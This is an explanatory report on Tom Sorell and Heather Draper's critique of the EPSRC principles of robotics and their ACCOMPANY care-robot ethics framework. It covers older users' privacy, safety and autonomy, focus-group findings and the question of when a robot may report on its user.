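# Tom Sorell and Heather Draper on privacy, safety and deception by companion robots

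## What were Sorell and Draper having second thoughts about?

A care robot helps a person with daily life at home or in an institution, for example by fetching things, giving reminders or calling for help. A companion robot provides company, with or without practical help. Both kinds need cameras or other sensors to work, and many have something like a face or a voice. Designers therefore have to decide what a robot may record, whom it may alert, and how lifelike it may seem.

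Tom Sorell is a philosopher at the University of Warwick. Heather Draper is a bioethicist who was at the University of Birmingham when they began to work on robots. They had written together on telecare, the remote monitoring of people in their own homes, before turning to robots that move about the house. Sorell and Draper (2017) reconsidered three of five principles of robotics that a group of experts had written in Britain in 2010. Their six-page paper, *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, appeared in *Connection Science*. Sorell had belonged to the group, so he was reconsidering principles he had helped write. Only the paper's abstract was available for this report, so everything attributed to the paper here comes from the abstract or from what later authors quote and report.

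### The ACCOMPANY robot

Sorell and Draper knew care robots from ACCOMPANY ("Acceptable robotiCs COMPanions for AgeiNg Years"), a project that the University of Hertfordshire coordinated from October 2011 to September 2014. It cost about €4.8 million, of which the EU paid about €3.7 million, according to CORDIS, the EU's register of research projects. The intended users were frail or isolated older people living at home, often alone, who still had capacity, meaning the legally recognised mental ability to make a given decision for oneself.

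The project partners adapted Care-O-bot 3, an existing upright robot with an arm and a tray from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. ACCOMPANY's *Project Final Report* describes the changes in detail. People in wheelchairs could not reach the touchscreen, which was part of the tray, so Fraunhofer's engineers put both on a jointed mount that turns and changes height. Other partners wrote software that let users choose how the robot should approach them. In one scenario, if the user had not had a drink for some time, the screen showed a reminder and an offer to go and fetch one together, because the project wanted people to keep doing things for themselves. Ceiling cameras tracked people around the room, a camera on the robot recognised their faces, and software classified what they were doing. The partners ran 101 user tests in Heerlen in the Netherlands, Troyes in France and Hatfield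 in England, and admitted at the end that the robot was "still far off" from working on its own in an older person's daily life.

Sorell and Draper, who were responsible for the ethics, set out the ACCOMPANY framework in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (2014). It consists of six values for designing care robots for older people, and it gives autonomy, a person's capacity to live by their own choices, priority even over safety. They argued that a middle-aged man who relies on his daughter for meals and laundry may still choose companions his family disapproves of, and they saw no reason to treat an older adult with mental capacity differently. They granted that the robot, Care-O-bot, had "presence", by which they meant that it could stop the person beside it from feeling alone, as a familiar cuddly toy does for a child at bedtime. But given its price and its "relatively meagre capabilities",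 they doubted that it was the right form for machine care to take, and thought a mix of simpler devices more likely.

Sorell and Draper's second thoughts in 2017 are directly about an older document, not this framework, which they had kept when the project closed (Draper and Sorell, 2014, *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework*).

### The EPSRC principles

In September 2010 two public funders of British research, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, held a retreat on robotics for people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. The retreat produced five rules for people who design, build and use robots, and seven broader messages for researchers. Sorell is one of the fourteen participants named as authors, but Draper is not. The EPSRC published the text online in 2011, and it first appeared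 in print, with only minor corrections, in *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017).

Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the participants had little guidance and did not have to produce rules or any other document, but that the academics wanted something to show for their time. The funders feared that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and told the participants that this would severely threaten the economy. The participants themselves were also concerned that nobody should treat a robot as a responsible party in law or deceive users about what a robot can do. Bryson says the academics agreed to a striking degree that the greatest moral hazard was the charisma of robots and the eagerness with which people identify with them. A company or a government could exploit that confusion,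 for instance by making the robot out to be responsible. Bryson is hardly neutral, since Bryson helped to write the principles and wants them to become law, but adds that other drafters agreed with this account.

The drafters offered their rules in place of the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Under those laws, a robot must not injure a human being or let one come to harm, must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. Boden and colleagues argue that these laws are impractical, because no robot can know every way a person might come to harm and orders confuse even people. Their main objection, though, is that Asimov addressed his laws to robots as if they were people, when only the humans who design and use robots can be held responsible under a law. The new rules therefore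 apply to humans. Bryson explains the first three as each correcting one of Asimov's laws. Because a robot cannot be responsible for a killing, the law against harm became a rule against making robots as weapons. The law requiring obedience became a rule requiring compliance with ordinary law. Because a robot has no self to protect, the law of self-protection became a rule to protect people from badly made robots.

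Sorell gave a further reason for dropping Asimov's laws in *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines*, a 2017 Robohub article for general readers. The laws put preventing harm above everything else, but a care robot meant to help an older person keep living their own life has to leave room, within limits, for risks the person has chosen, such as a steep walk. The EPSRC principles have no such law, but they include a rule about safety that raises the same difficulty.

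Sorell and Draper's paper doesn't deal with two of the five principles. Principle 1 rules out designing robots solely or mainly as weapons, except for national security, and Principle 5 requires that people be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

### The 2016 workshop and the special issues

The drafters had called their rules "a living document", and on 4 April 2016 the AISB, the UK's leading society for research in artificial intelligence, held a workshop in Sheffield to review them. Tony Prescott chaired it. The organisers had openly invited commentaries and asked contributors to judge the principles by three criteria: validity (whether they are right about what robots are and how people relate to them), sufficiency (whether they cover enough) and utility (whether developers, users and lawmakers can use them). The programme included all fourteen submissions.

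Prescott and Szollosy (2017) report in *Ethical principles of robotics* that the workshop participants voted on fourteen proposed amendments, additions and reflections, six of which won at least 67 per cent of the vote. They also concluded unanimously that the principles needed amending "through a thorough and inclusive process". Bryson, one of the organisers, was warier, arguing in a commentary written for the workshop that a policy document works only if it is hard to change, and that any replacement should take at least as much effort to produce as the original.

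Sorell and Draper's contribution to the workshop was titled "Second Thoughts About Privacy, Security and Deception". After peer review and revision, the commentaries filled two issues of *Connection Science* in 2017. Issue 29(2) contained the principles, Bryson's commentary, general criticism and a piece on weapons, while issue 29(3) was devoted to Principles 2 to 5. Sorell and Draper's paper is on pages 217 to 222 of issue 29(3), with "safety" replacing "security" in the title.

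### Three principles and three complaints

In their abstract, Sorell and Draper say they will point out difficulties in interpreting Principles 2, 3 and 4 and try to resolve some conflicts between the principles. They trace some of the difficulties to autonomy, which can be a goal in designing a care robot. Such a robot is meant to help someone live by their own choices, so it raises questions that don't arise with a power tool.

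The drafters wrote two versions of each principle, one "semi-legal" and one for a general audience, and added a commentary. The two versions do not always match.

The semi-legal version of Principle 2 begins "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents" and adds that people should design and operate robots to comply, as far as is practicable, with "existing laws, fundamental rights & freedoms, including privacy". The general version is "Robots should be designed and operated to comply with existing law, including privacy." In the commentary, the drafters say that designers are not lawyers and need reminding that a robot which does its task as well as possible may conflict with people's rights. Their example is a care robot that might usefully collect information about a vulnerable person around the clock and send it to a hospital. The designer has to balance that benefit against the person's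 privacy and right to control their own life, which includes refusing treatment. The drafters suggest a time limit on stored data and an off-switch, and they insist that one or more human beings will be responsible whenever a robot's actions break the law. Bryson explains that privacy is mentioned specifically because a robot at home has access to conversations and daily schedules, and the household may take it for a pet or a trusted member of the family and forget that it can communicate with the outside world.

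Sorell and Draper criticize Principle 2 because there are competing legal and philosophical understandings of privacy, and the wording leaves room for both. The semi-legal version places privacy among fundamental rights and freedoms, which stand beside existing laws, while the general version treats it as part of existing law. Two designers may reach different answers if one asks whether a recording is lawful and the other asks whether it wrongs the person recorded. Neither version settles which designer has understood the principle.

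Principle 3 looks the least contentious. It begins "Robots are products", and in the semi-legal version they should be designed "using processes which assure their safety and security". The general version adds only a comparison: "as with other products, they should be designed to be safe and secure". The commentary covers household appliances, children's toys, quality marks, software testing and protection from hackers. The drafters wanted such standards in place before any robot reaches the market. They also record removing a phrase that would have let makers or owners equip a robot to defend itself, for example with a built-in taser.

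Here Sorell and Draper complain of a tension with Principle 2, between safety and privacy. The tension arises once safety includes keeping the user from harm, since a robot can hardly do that without monitoring the user. The drafters' own example of round-the-clock data collection is a case of this. The tension is less obvious in the commentary, which treats a safe robot as a soundly made one, because a robot can be soundly made without recording anybody. But even this narrower sense of safety can conflict with privacy. In *I spy, with my little sensor*, a paper in the same issue, Schafer and Edwards (2017), two legal scholars, one of whom had helped to draft the principles, imagine a self-driving robot whose sensors vandals might cover with paint. Hiding the sensors makes an accident less likely, but it also makes it harder for passers-by to avoid being filmed.

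Principle 4 concerns deception, and the drafters found it the hardest of the five to express. It begins "Robots are manufactured artefacts". Under the semi-legal version, designers must not make robots "in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and must make their "machine nature" transparent. The general version doesn't mention transparency and instead reads "the illusion of emotions and intent should not be used to exploit vulnerable users". Taken alone, that wording permits the illusion as long as nobody uses it to exploit vulnerable users.

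The drafters take a similar view in their commentary. They write that robot toys may give comfort and a form of companionship to people who cannot keep a pet, but they worry that a manufacturer might wait until the owner is attached to the toy and then claim that it has needs, at the expense of the owner or the family. They accept that a robot may give the impression of real intelligence, and think this is sometimes desirable, provided that anyone who owns it or deals with it can "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it really is. A visible bar-code or a public register might make this possible. Bryson worries about people who invest too much in their machines, to the point of hiring a house sitter so that the robot will not be lonely. Some roboticists had objected that a robot cannot relieve loneliness without deceiving. Bryson treats that as a question for experiment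 and doubts the premise, since people also become emotionally engaged with fictional characters.

Sorell and Draper express "some scepticism" about how this principle applies, not about whether exploiting vulnerable people is wrong. Much depends on what counts as deception. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), who disagree with them, report in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that Sorell and Draper hold an intention-based account, on which deception requires someone to create a false belief on purpose. On the Sharkeys' own effect-based account, a false impression can deceive a person even if nobody meant to create it. The wording of Principle 4 does not decide between the two accounts. Its reference to designing a robot deceptively in order to exploit someone seems to concern the designer's purpose, while transparency depends on what the user can find out, whatever the designer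 intended. The British standard on the ethical design of robots, BS 8611, which incorporated the principles in 2016, is more definite. According to Bryson, it lists deception as a hazard whether or not anyone intended it.

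## Did the ACCOMPANY framework change after older people and carers were consulted?

The framework itself hardly changed. After 123 older people and carers in three countries discussed how a care robot should behave, Sorell and Draper kept all six values, with autonomy still first. But they now thought that safety might matter more than they had supposed, and that much depends on what the user agrees to before the robot arrives.

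### Six values, with autonomy first

Draper and Sorell (2012), in *Identification and discussion of relevant ethical norms for the development and use*, drew up the first version of the framework, and the version they published in 2014 differs little from it. They define the values as follows:

- Autonomy is being able to set goals in life and choose the means to them.
- Independence is being able to carry out one's goals without other people's permission, help or material resources.
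- Enablement is having the means to realise one's goals and choices, or having access to them.
- Safety is being able to avoid pain or harm readily.
- Privacy is being able to pursue one's goals and act on one's choices unobserved.
- Social connectedness is keeping in regular touch with friends and loved ones, and being able to meet new people of one's own choosing in safety.

Autonomy and independence are easy to confuse. Sorell and Draper give the example of someone who chooses to be a sailor but can only go to sea if a shipping company offers work. The choice is autonomous, but the sailor would be independent only if they owned a suitable boat. A robot can also enable its user without making them more independent. If it fetches every drink, the user has the means to get one but may become less able to fetch a drink unaided.

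The argument for putting autonomy first starts from ordinary adult life. All six values underlie that life, and Sorell and Draper extend them to old age unless there is a reason not to. They don't accept frailty as a reason, because many younger people are forgetful or immobile and are still allowed to make their own decisions.

Sorell and Draper deny that safety comes first in general, because not every threat to safety ends in major injury. Someone may prefer a week of bruises to sitting still or using a walker. Sorell and Draper do concede that a robot should refuse to drop its user over a balcony, since it could not normally tell whether the user was competent to make the request. A fall that is minor at 45 may not be minor at 90, but they still want a high threshold for overriding the user, because a low one would leave little autonomy to protect. They value privacy partly because it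 serves autonomy, since people who are alone can find out what they can still do. If the bath overflows, the robot may turn off the water, but it should then ask the user, not an outsider, what to do next.

The framework applies only to older people who have mental capacity, are only moderately disabled and mostly live alone. This restriction helps with the awkward objection that the framework ignores carers' hard work and that people's freedom to take risks should shrink as they come to depend on others. Sorell and Draper replied that people in this group are not highly dependent, and that the burden of proof generally lies with carers.

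### The focus groups

Draper and Sorell admitted in 2012 that the common sense of philosophers and technologists might be a bad guide to what older people need or prefer. The project therefore held 21 focus groups with older people, informal carers (relatives, friends and others who help without pay) and formal carers (paid and trained). Draper, Sorell and colleagues (2014), in *Ethical Dimensions of Human-Robot Interactions in the Care of Older People*, give the numbers:

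| Country | Older people | Informal carers | Formal carers |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3 groups, 19 people | 3 groups, 15 people | 3 groups, 18 people |
| Netherlands | 2 groups, 10 people | 2 groups, 11 people | 2 groups, 14 people |
| UK | 4 groups, 26 people | 1 group, 4 people | 1 group, 6 people |

The older people were aged 62 to 95. Most participants came from the project's existing user panels and had already encountered the robot, while those in Birmingham watched a video of it.

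The facilitators did not show participants the framework. In *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, Draper and Sorell (2016) explain that they wanted to see whether spontaneous answers would agree with it or call it into question. They also expected people to find it hard to discuss values in the abstract, so the groups discussed four fictional owners of a Care-O-bot. Marie, 78, has leg ulcers and ought to walk more, but ignores the robot's prompts and tells her nurse she is moving about. Frank, 89, has one friend to talk to about fishing, and his daughter wants the robot to steer him towards an online forum. Nina, 70, has been rude to her family and cleaners since a stroke, and her robot withholds help until she asks politely. Louis, 75, often falls and plays poker online, and his family want to control both.

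The partners recorded and transcribed every session. They could not afford to translate everything, so Draper and Sorell worked from the six British transcripts and six translated ones, one from each kind of group in France and in the Netherlands. They looked for passages that matched the six values and noted other themes that participants raised themselves. The French and Dutch facilitators then coded the other nine transcripts in the original languages, looking for new themes and anything that contradicted the first results. Draper and Sorell report high agreement between coders, but Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, add that nobody formally measured it.

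### What older people and carers said

On autonomy, all three kinds of group agreed that age alone was no reason to take decisions away from someone, but that losing mental capacity could be. The older people mostly thought that the user's wishes should prevail if persuasion failed. Informal carers expected that they might have to give in. Formal carers accepted that they could not force anyone but made fewer concessions, because they had to divide their time fairly among their clients.

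Many participants had little objection to trickery. One in France suggested opening the fishing forum on Frank's robot and pretending to have pressed the wrong button. Draper and Sorell note that moral philosophers usually think intentional deception undermines autonomy, but they concluded from such answers that it might be acceptable to press someone to try something for a limited time. The participants thought only a human could do this well. A robot can repeat itself without losing patience, but Draper and Sorell regard wearing people down as closer to coercion than persuasion.

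Independence came up less. A few participants worried that people who let the robot fetch and carry would lose the ability to do it themselves. Opinions on enablement varied with the habit. Hardly anyone minded reminders to take medicine, but many objected to a robot that discouraged smoking or drinking. In *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, Draper, Sorell and colleagues describe a national difference in how the older people responded to Nina's case. The Dutch groups valued politeness more, even to a machine, and were more willing to let the robot encourage it. A British participant thought that having to say please to a machine for a cup of tea was infantilising.

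Draper and Sorell made a related criticism of the ACCOMPANY robot's offers to do things with the user. They argue that such an offer helps someone who is afraid of tripping in the park, but that offering to go along with someone who dislikes walking in the rain ignores the person's reason for refusing.

Older people raised few objections to health professionals seeing the robot's data, but were more divided about relatives seeing it. Jenkins and Draper were surprised that the older people's groups were the most willing to accept monitoring, since it was their privacy at stake, although some of them called monitoring unethical or "Big Brother-ish". Formal carers feared that the robot would monitor them too. Draper and Sorell did not think this violated carers' privacy, and thought that recording the older person undressed or in private conversation was a greater problem.

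Older people and informal carers both valued social connectedness, while formal carers talked more about how a robot could not reproduce their own dealings with clients. Some participants distinguished being alone from being lonely, but most still favoured coaxing Frank. Jenkins and Draper do not think a robot's company is inherently worse than a person's, but they expect it to be less rewarding for now. They add that a user may stop trusting a companion that passes information to the care team. They would make companionship the robot's secondary role because they expect physical healthcare to bring more benefit.

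### Louis, his poker and his falls

Louis has had a weak leg since an accident in his forties. His daughters-in-law bring food, clean and do his laundry. He falls about once a week and usually gets up with the robot's help, but recently he lay on the floor for several hours, unable to reach the toilet, and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law took turns staying with him while he recovered and found out about the poker. They have taken away his walking sticks so that he has to use a frame. They want the poker site blocked, and they want the robot to alert them as soon as he falls. Louis says the money is his and he doesn't want people rushing round every time he falls.

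Many participants sided with Louis on gambling unless he was heading for debt. Some formal carers suspected the family of protecting an inheritance. According to Jenkins and Draper, it was older people who thought the family's interests might be legitimate, because the children would have to deal with the consequences. Others avoided taking sides by defining the robot's role. A British participant compared the robot to a nurse, whom nobody would expect to come in and suggest a game of poker. On that view, the robot may block the gambling site, but Louis is still free to gamble some other way.

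Participants mostly thought the decision about the sticks needed medical advice. Several also said his sons, not his daughters-in-law, should be dealing with him, even though the daughters-in-law were caring for him.

The predominant view in all the groups was that the robot should summon help if Louis fell, whatever he wanted. The usual compromise was to give him time to get up first, and one Dutch formal carer proposed an alarm after ten minutes in the same spot. Louis might choose whom the robot alerted, as long as it alerted someone. A British formal carer would have told him that they could no longer support him at home without alerts.

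The participants departed furthest from the framework over who decides what counts as an emergency. Sorell and Draper had suggested that competent users might decide this, so that a fall they can cope with need not be one. The participants accepted this only for as long as Louis might still get up. The framework allows exceptions for threats to life or physical well-being, but several hours on the floor and a treatable infection are somewhere between minor and major harm, and it has no rule for such a case. One reason to side with the participants, which Jenkins and Draper offer, is that limiting someone's autonomy in the short term can protect it in the longer term, as when an alarm that Louis resents might allow him to stay in his own home.

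### An agreement instead of a revision

In October 2014 Draper and Sorell concluded that the framework did not need significant addition or revision. They considered value for money, which participants had mentioned, and reciprocal care, because some French users seemed ready to look after the robot like a pet, but added neither as a seventh value. What they thought the framework needed was a way of putting autonomy into practice. Participants had often settled a dispute by supposing that the user had accepted conditions when the robot came, and Draper and Sorell had already suggested something similar in 2012. They now proposed an agreement between the user and whoever provides the robot, such as a housing or health authority. It would cover:

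- the provider's purposes in offering the robot, which they assume include autonomous and independent living;
- what the robot can do, which of its functions the user would find useful, and how the user can refuse or stop co-operating with it;
- a trial period with the robot, and perhaps a trial period without it;
- what data the robot keeps and passes to the provider, to formal carers and to family, with a veto for the user in normal circumstances;
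- how much non-co-operation would lead to an interview about removing the robot, at which the user could see and discuss the evidence.

They also suggested letting users pause the monitoring for short, defined periods, and said the agreement could in principle fix what counts as an emergency. Ideally someone would go through all this with each user face to face.

They also proposed removing the sad face that the robot's tablet showed when the user ignored a prompt, and adding an "ask-me-later" button for prompts that were not medically urgent.

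The agreement lets Draper and Sorell keep ranking autonomy first while allowing the robot to refuse an order. They argue that if a user accepted the robot on the understanding that it would help with tasks and not take them over, that agreement outweighs a later lazy choice. Nobody should force the user to comply, but the provider may take the robot away if the user will not co-operate with it. They also think it fair to withdraw a robot that has done its job, just as a patient returns crutches once a leg has mended. Draper and colleagues noticed that this gives a user who wants to keep the robot a reason to recover slowly.

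A more serious difficulty is that people might not sign freely. One older participant in Britain said that Marie ought to pay some attention to her robot, but assumed that nobody had told Marie to choose between the robot and a care home. But an informal carer in Britain wanted people to sign for the robot as the alternative to a care home. In 2012 Draper and Sorell had mentioned the worry that "this or nothing" offers could undermine genuine willingness. In 2014 they said that people who could not accept the terms might need alternatives, but did not say what these would be.

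### Safety gains weight

Draper and Sorell described the results more strongly in their article, published online in December 2016 and in print in 2017, than in their 2014 report. In the report they wrote that participants sometimes thought other values, particularly safety, "nearly as weighty or equally weighty". In the article they changed this to "as weighty or even more weighty than autonomy", though both texts rest on the same 21 groups. Elsewhere in the article they put protection from serious harm only "close in importance to autonomy", so they still ranked autonomy above everything except safety in some cases of serious harm. They had partly allowed that exception from the start.

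Draper and Sorell also came to think that informal carers' interests should play a part in negotiations over the robot, because people who depend on others' goodwill have a reason not to make extra work for them. Jenkins and Draper went further and said that an older person's interests should sometimes give way, for instance when online gambling could leave a carer with debts.

Draper and Sorell gave privacy roughly the same weight as before, with the user normally controlling who sees the data, but they changed how they defined it. They first defined privacy as being able to act unobserved. In both later texts they discuss it as restricted access to information about a person, which makes the robot's watching matter less and other people's access to its data matter more. They also changed their definition of safety from an ability to avoid harm to insulation from harm, which other people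 may provide. The later definition fits more easily with an alarm Louis cannot switch off. They did not count either change as a revision.

### How far focus groups can settle the matter

Draper and Sorell's method, "empirical bioethics", combines philosophical argument with evidence about what the people affected think. Their reason for consulting users comes from the framework itself, since a robot can hardly promote people's autonomy if its designers have not asked what they want. But they did not treat the answers as decisive, and had said before the results came in that a feature might be justified on therapeutic grounds even if older people disliked it. Afterwards they described some of the participants' concerns about safety as "highly paternalistic" and possibly a reflection of general attitudes to older people. They also noticed that participants treated the robot as a servant in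 Nina's case and as a health worker in Louis's, to suit the conclusion they wanted to reach.

They admit that the scenarios almost certainly biased the results, because they were written to bring out tensions between the six values. Other values might have emerged if the robot had expressed affection or praised its user, and no scenario involved two people sharing a robot. They add that only quantitative research could show how widely people hold these views. The failure to find a seventh value is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete, especially since the coders were looking for the original six.

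The answers about falls count for more because they went against the order that Draper and Sorell had proposed, although the story of the infection may have encouraged those answers. They are good evidence that many people would find it hard to accept a robot that stands by while its owner lies on the floor. But the participants' discomfort does not show whether Louis is entitled to such a robot, because that is a moral question.

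## When may a care robot record its user and tell others?

In their 2014 framework, Sorell and Draper say a care robot should not normally be able to report on its user to outsiders, or let anyone into the home, without the user's permission. They allow exceptions for some falls and for incapacitated users. Two of their complaints about the EPSRC principles bear on this rule, one about what privacy is and the other about how much of it a user should give up for safety.

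### Privacy in law and in philosophy

Under Principle 2, designers should respect privacy, but Sorell and Draper object that legal and philosophical understandings of privacy compete. The law alone contains several understandings. Data-protection law, for example, governs what organisations do with information about people. The main EU statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, and Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU. *Toward privacy-sensitive human–robot interaction* (Chatzimichali, Harrison and Chrysostomou, 2021) describes the GDPR as covering "any information related to an identified or identifiable natural person". An organisation needs a legal basis for handling this information, such as the person's consent, and must not keep it longer than its purpose requires.

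The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights protect privacy more broadly, as a human right. Health workers also have duties of confidentiality. Blake (2020), in the *Temple Law Review*, imagines the outcry if a doctor put a camera in a patient's home and watched her bathe, or recorded what she ate and whether she went out. He warns that unregulated care robots might do all of this. Rumbold and Pierscionek (2017), in *Does your electronic butler owe you a duty of confidentiality?*, conclude that in some cases it does. This is hard to reconcile with Principle 2, which makes humans the responsible agents. For Boden and colleagues, the duty would have to fall on whoever makes, supplies or runs the robot.

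Philosophers ask what people lose when they lose privacy, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Sorell and Draper first answered that people lose the ability to act unobserved, and in later work they wrote about access to information. Other theorists think privacy covers more than both of these. Chatzimichali and colleagues cite a classification with eight types, including privacy of the body, places, decisions and the company one keeps. They also accept that an organisation can comply with data-protection rules without protecting anyone's privacy.

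Suppose an 80-year-old widow agrees to let her robot send her daughter a daily summary of when she gets up, what the robot fetches for her and when she goes to bed, so that the daughter will notice if she falls ill. The company uses the information for nothing else, deletes it after a month and lets her stop the summaries whenever she likes. But every Thursday the robot fetches two wine glasses and she goes to bed at two in the morning. The daughter works out that her mother is seeing someone. If the mother stops the summaries on Thursdays, the daughter will learn almost as much from the gap.

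The company could comply fully with the GDPR and the mother would still have lost control over information she wanted to keep private. She agreed to let her daughter know if she was ill, but not when she had guests. A designer who checked only the law could stop at the consent form, even though a less revealing design might also protect the mother's health, such as one that messages the daughter only when something seems wrong.

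Equating privacy with existing law is also a problem because the law changes. The GDPR began to apply in 2018, after the EPSRC published the principles in 2011 and Sorell and Draper's paper appeared in 2017. Designers then had to meet a new legal standard, although older people's reasons for wanting privacy had not changed.

### Who receives the information

Sorell and Draper don't think monitoring is wrong in itself. In *Telecare, surveillance, and the welfare state* (2012), they argued that the main objection to telecare is that it may deepen its users' isolation, not that it is intrusive, and that some ways of organising it enhance privacy. Some users complain of "Big Brother". Sorell and Draper reply that a state spies on people to collect evidence against them, for the benefit of the state or the wider public, while telecare exists for the benefit of the person it monitors. In Western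 countries it is installed only with that person's consent, and an alarm leads to a rescue. Someone who agrees to have sensors at home accepts "a certain loss of privacy" in return for quicker help.

This is a good defence of a fall alarm, but a much weaker defence of sending information to the robot's manufacturer. Coggins, a robot ethicist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, writes in *Friends are not “electric” (characters)* (2025) that companion robots and similar machines "almost always transmit" what they receive from their users to their manufacturers. This is a generalisation, not a finding from an audit of one product.

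In the earlier *Rethinking Privacy in the Age of Social Robots*, Coggins (2024) describes in more detail what such a machine might collect. Coggins imagines a robot modelled on products such as Jibo, a household assistant. It has cameras for eyes and a microphone, and it converses using a language program on the maker's server. It might overhear a couple discussing their finances or film someone who undresses thinking they are alone. Because it chats like a friend, its owner may also tell it things they would tell few people. The maker wants the recordings to improve the robot's speech, and technology companies often pay people to watch videos from their products to train their software. The maker might also sell the data, or hackers might steal it.

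Hardly any of this helps the person in the house, so consent is almost the only justification for it, and that consent is often weak. Chatzimichali and colleagues compared the privacy policies and terms of eight consumer robot companies with international privacy guidelines from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and found that the documents differed significantly. They add that most people rarely read such documents.

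It is also unclear how much of a robot's data the law protects. Chatzimichali and colleagues are sure that a picture of a face is personal data, but less sure about the times when someone is active or needs a reminder to take medicine. Data from a robot vacuum cleaner may count as non-personal and still reveal the household's habits. Anonymous data can become personal again when someone combines it with other records. A robot's maker could therefore collect information that seems harmless but later turns out not to be.

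### Safety without an audience

Sorell and Draper's second complaint is that privacy, under Principle 2, is in tension with safety, under Principle 3. Part of the tension disappears if the robot warns the user instead of somebody else, as Sorell and Draper had recommended in 2014. A smoke sensor can alert the householder, who can set off an alarm if they cannot cope. A pillbox sensor can alert a healthy user, rather than a remote carer, that the tablets are still there, and the user can then decide whether to take them. Sorell and Draper prefer equipment that monitors hazards to equipment that monitors the householder. They mention surveys in which people with telecare disliked losing control over who found out that they were becoming frail.

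That leaves the user who hears the warning and carries on. Sorell discusses such a person in the 2017 Robohub article on Asimov's laws. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The overriding purpose of a care robot is to prolong the period in which older people can act on their own choices and lead their own lives.
2. Competent adults may take risks with their own safety, and this doesn't stop being true when they grow old.
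3. To respect such a decision is neither to prevent it nor to inform other people about it.
4. So a care robot should, within limits, neither stop a competent user from taking a risk nor report the user for it.

Sorell makes the first premise conditional. If a robot is mainly meant to keep an elderly person safe, Asimov's law against letting anyone come to harm suits it well. The argument therefore does not apply to a robot that a user has knowingly accepted as a safety monitor.

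Sorell's example is an older person who wants to take a steep walk. Falling is an everyday hazard after 65, and someone may rationally prefer living with the after-effects of a fall to living under heavy monitoring, insulated from all danger. The robot should let this person take the walk. On Sorell's principle, it should also tell no one if they slip, bruise a hip and limp home.

The third premise needs the most support, because telling someone about an activity does not in itself prevent it. A son who learns about his mother's walk might do nothing, but he might also start to ring every morning or press her to give up walking. If she expects that, she may stay at home. In the focus-group scenario, Louis's family took away his walking sticks. Even if nobody interferes, the user no longer controls who knows about the fall, and that is a loss of privacy.

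Sorell limits the rule to cases in which "only minor injury results". A robot that has to decide as its user leaves the house cannot apply this limit literally, because nobody yet knows what will result. The limit has to depend on what injury is likely. If it excluded every case in which serious injury is possible, the robot would have to report every steep walk, since any of them could end in a broken hip.

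The limit is also narrower than the one in the 2014 framework, where Sorell and Draper said autonomy might outweigh even harm that is "not-so-minor but tolerable and survivable". A broken wrist is survivable but hardly minor, so a user's choice to take a walk likely to cause one might prevail under the 2014 limit but not under the later one. Sorell was writing for a general audience in 2017 and may simply have chosen the less controversial case.

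### Harder cases

Suppose the same person wants to take the same walk when the ground is icy, after fainting twice that week. Serious injury is now likely, so under Sorell's limit the robot no longer has a duty to keep quiet. But the premises don't explain why, since 45-year-old mountaineers also risk their lives and nobody thinks their equipment should report this to their parents. If older adults have the same freedom to take risks, a large risk cannot be enough to justify a report.

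A better reason, from Sorell and Draper's balcony case, is that the robot cannot normally tell whether its user is competent. A mistake about that matters far more if the worst outcome is death than if it is a bruise. This is a stronger reason to put the user in touch with a person who can judge competence, such as a nurse on the telephone, than to alert the family.

The case is easier when the user has already fallen and does not respond. Sorell and Draper expect a robot to abandon what it is doing when it detects a fall or a sudden change in vital signs. They would expect the same of a human helper who respected autonomy, because a medical emergency disrupts a person's ability to exercise it. An unconscious user is not making a choice that telling others would override.

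Loss of capacity is a harder case because it is usually gradual. The argument so far applies only to competent adults, and the robot may have the first evidence that its user is losing competence. Telecare sensors can already detect an outside door that opens at odd hours or stays open too long. If the robot never reports such events, nobody may notice that the user has lost the capacity that justified its silence, but if it reports all of them, it will also report on competent people who like to go out at night. The agreement that Sorell and Draper proposed between user and provider could help. While users still have capacity, they could choose which signs the robot may report and to whom, ideally a doctor who can assess them. People who lose capacity also keep some claim to privacy. Someone with dementia may need others to know that they have left the house, but that does not justify filming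 them in the bath.

The user's autonomy cannot justify recording a friend who comes to tea, because it covers only the user's own risks and choices, and the friend has not agreed to be recorded. The GDPR's definition of personal data covers any identifiable person, including visitors. But the ACCOMPANY robot was meant to tell its user apart from other people in the home so that it could give the user's orders more weight, and a robot that does this with a camera has to look at visitors too. It could discard their images at once and keep no record of who came, which would also protect the user. In one of Sorell and Draper's examples, an older person has a younger visitor of the opposite sex, and the family suspects the visitor of being after money. A log would reveal visits that the older person wants to keep from the family.

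A daughter may pay for the robot that her mother uses. Boden and colleagues say that it is sometimes the owner's job to supervise the user, but their example is a parent who has bought a robot to play with a child, and an older adult with capacity is not in that position. Sorell and Draper compare a companion robot to the paid companions of late eighteenth- and early nineteenth-century England, who lived in their employer's house and could be the employer's confidantes. They also say that a robot in the role of a servant should keep household matters private. In those arrangements, the person who paid was normally the person whose secrets were at stake. When a daughter pays, the secrets are her mother's, and Sorell and Draper's reasons for discretion all favour the mother. They describe the ACCOMPANY robot as sensitive to the user's wishes before those of others, and deny that it is the family's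 representative in the house.

The daughter can still threaten to stop paying for the robot, and a mother who depends on it may agree to reports for fear of losing it. Paying does not entitle the daughter to make that threat, but no setting on the robot can prevent it. She might also come to treat the reports as a substitute for visits, and if the visits stop, the mother loses company as well as privacy. Draper and Sorell observe in *Telecare, remote monitoring and care* that remote and impersonal monitoring seems to fall short of providing care.

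### When the robot itself is the intrusion

Coggins argues that most robot ethicists consider only the danger to privacy from what somebody might learn, and so miss a different kind of harm. A house guest who will not leave intrudes on their hosts' privacy without finding out anything new about them. So does a stranger who asks about someone's family history, even if the person refuses to answer. People need to withdraw from company now and then, and Coggins thinks a robot that behaves like a companion can prevent this even if it gathers no data.

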